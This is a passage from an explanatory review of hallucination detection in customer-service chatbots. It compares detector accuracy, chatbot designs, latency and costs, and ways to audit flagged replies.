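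Just over half of the 1,575 labelled sentences had nothing to verify, and the share ranged from 35% for the bank to 59% for the broadband provider. On the verifiable sentences, the second classifier's F1 for unsupported claims ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 across brands. When both classifiers ran in sequence, the average F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.85 because the first one also makes mistakes. A single model with three labels did worse, at 0.79, mainly because it confused small talk with unsupported claims.

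These scores rest on few examples, with only about 14 unsupported sentences in the bank's test set. The share of unsupported sentences is also a poor measure of the brands' own chatbots, because Zimmerman and colleagues added replies from other models for variety. The second classifier made more mistakes when the retrieved articles matched the question poorly, which is also when a chatbot is most likely to answer without evidence. Giving the classifier earlier turns during training made no meaningful difference.

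### The better chatbot depends on the unit

*HalluDetect* also compares five versions of the consumer-law chatbot. Vanilla is the basic version, and the prompt-engineered version has stricter instructions. EditorBot calls the model a second time to rewrite each draft, while FactChecker splits the draft into claims and checks them. AgentBot divides the work among roles such as paralegal and lawyer. A language model played the user in about 30 conversations with each version, and HalluDetect counted the errors.

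| Chatbot | Hallucinations per turn, all turns pooled | Hallucinations per turn, averaged by conversation | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.817 | 0.790 | 60.0% |
| Prompt-engineered | 0.769 | 0.894 | 63.3% |
| EditorBot | 0.448 | 0.474 | 56.7% |
| FactChecker | 0.587 | 0.586 | 50.0% |
| AgentBot | 0.416 | 0.428 | 46.7% |

EditorBot has fewer hallucinations per turn than FactChecker, but they affect more of its conversations. FactChecker has about four errors in each affected conversation, compared with just under three for EditorBot. A company that pays someone to correct each error would prefer EditorBot, while one that loses a customer after any error would prefer FactChecker. The averaging method can also change the ranking. The prompt-engineered version does better than Vanilla when all turns are pooled but worse when each conversation counts equally.

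EditorBot and FactChecker differ by only two affected conversations out of 30, which could easily be chance. Also, if the detector's precision is the same here as in the experts' conversations, nearly half of the errors it flagged are false alarms.

The prompts may also favour EditorBot. Its editing prompt and HalluDetect's detection prompt describe the same three kinds of error in almost the same words, so EditorBot removes the errors HalluDetect looks for. FactChecker's final prompt instead instructs the model to leave unverifiable statements unchanged, although HalluDetect counts many of these as hallucinations.

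**Simulated users.** Vanilla's simulated conversations averaged about three turns, compared with seven when legal experts asked the questions. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations with human users than with simulated ones, both per turn and per conversation. The human users asked for specific things the assistant could not supply, such as a weather forecast or a web address. Labelling may explain part of the difference, because participants judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones.

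Simulation can still predict the effect of a change. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, describe how the delivery company DoorDash simulates customers using past support conversations. They built a yes-or-no hallucination judge and revised its prompt until its precision and recall against human labels were high enough. They then reorganised the information the chatbot receives, which cut hallucinations in simulation by 90%, and they report that the improvement carried over to live traffic. They do not give the rates before and after, so hallucinations could have fallen from 20% to 2% or from 1% to 0.1%, which would leave an operator with very different amounts of checking to do.

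### Checking a reply while the customer waits

Zimmerman and colleagues timed their two classifiers at 391 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 295 for GPT-3.5 and 1,023 for a fine-tuned Mistral model. They assumed three verifiable claims per reply, so checking them one after another would take the two classifiers about 1.2 seconds. Parallel checks would be faster but need more hardware.

Zimmerman and colleagues' classifiers cost about a fifth as much as GPT-3.5. By their figures, a brand with 2 million conversations a month and five replies in each would pay about $28,000 a year, compared with $133,000 for GPT-3.5. The models and prices are from 2024, but an operator can repeat the calculation with current ones.

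HalluDetect is much slower. It processes about 69,000 tokens per conversation, 2.5 times as many as the chatbot, and its developers estimate a running time of 1,388 seconds, or about three minutes per turn. The estimate is probably too high because they assume that reading text takes as long as writing it. Even so, HalluDetect suits audits of finished conversations better than live blocking, although its developers also recommend it for real-time use.

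*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DoorDash's chatbot for its delivery workers. A more sophisticated check on every reply had proved too slow and expensive, so DoorDash replaced it with a two-stage check. The first stage measures how similar a reply is to passages in the help articles. Replies that closely match an article pass, and a language model checks the rest against the articles and the conversation.

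Similarity is a weak test for small contradictions. "1% of the original loan amount" is nearly identical to the bank's real rule, "1% of the outstanding balance", so a check like this could accept it without further review. In the Korean field test, wrong numbers made up 22 of the 224 confirmed hallucinations.

Jia and colleagues report that the system cut hallucinations by 90%, but they call latency a notable drawback. When a reply fails the check, the chatbot may have to write another and check that too. They suggest handing such cases to a human agent, which is practical as long as few replies fail. If the detector had a false-alarm rate like GPT-5's on K-FinHallu, it would send human agents about one in nine of the chatbot's faithful replies.

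Average times also don't show how long the slowest checks take. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that allows or blocks the actions of AI agents. On one accelerator, 90% of its checks finished within 100 milliseconds at every load tested, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% took longer than that. At that load, a customer who asks eight questions has about an 8% chance of encountering at least one of those slow checks.

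### What reviewers find behind the alarms

The share of replies that a live detector flags is easy to track, but *Persona Guardrail* warns that block rates are not estimates of false alarms or misses. Those require labelled examples. The flagged share, a, combines correct flags and false alarms. If the detector's recall r and false-alarm rate f are known, the prevalence follows from them:

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

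If GPT-5 flagged 15% of the bank's replies, the prevalence of hallucinations, based on its detection and false-alarm rates on K-FinHallu, would be (0.15 − 0.109) / (0.775 − 0.109), or about 6%. But GPT-5's false-alarm rate on the benchmark is uncertain. It could be roughly 8% to 14%, which would put the prevalence anywhere from 10% down to under 2%.

Reviewing flagged replies can show which ones are actual hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags on answers about heart treatment. Experts confirmed 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to mistakes by the checker. The other 87 were deviations between sources or mismatches between guideline versions. The audit was part of a research evaluation, but a bank's chatbot could have the same version problem after a fee changes.

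The audit results also suggest first reviewing items flagged in all four tested versions of the system. These were real hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one. Two thirds of the confirmed hallucinations had a wrong numeric threshold or misstated the strength of the guideline's recommendation, errors that are easy to miss in a quick review.

A second model can reduce the number of flags people have to read. *MAM-AI* (2026) evaluates a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its first detector, Lynx, caught almost all hallucinations but had a precision of only 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and sorted it by type. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. This second check removes false alarms but cannot recover errors that Lynx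 misses.

Catching the last few errors can require many extra checks. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 genuine errors in *HalluPeer*'s real peer reviews, with about three false alarms. The fine-tuned detector found all 20, but needed about 250 extra checks to catch the last three. Those checks might be worthwhile for a bank's mortgage advice but not for its branch opening hours.

Reviewing only flagged replies cannot reveal what the detector missed. The system in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* sends flagged replies to people and unflagged ones to stronger language models. If those models disagree with the detector, the reply is left out of the training data. This keeps the labels clean, but the detector's misses are most likely to be among the discarded replies. DoorDash's reviewers also read a random sample of conversations, so they may find errors that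 no automatic check flagged.

Some alarms result from gaps in the documents. Stoianov and colleagues checked 2,760 past replies by T-Tech's human operators against the information available to the chatbot. About a quarter of the factual claims lacked full support, and 45% of the replies had at least one unresolved claim or question. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. A grounding detector would flag many of these replies even though the operators may have been right. T-Tech's staff used the results to add missing rules to the documents and give the chatbot access to more records.

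A lower alarm rate can also come with less helpful replies. In T-Tech's offline test, 8.6% of the text answers from the chosen version of the agent were flagged, compared with 13.6% for an earlier training method. But 71.5% of its responses addressed the customer's need, compared with 80.4% for the earlier method. In the live trial, however, the chosen version closed slightly more conversations without a human operator (84.4% against 82.2%), and experts found critical errors in fewer of its reviewed conversations (0.9% against 3.1%).
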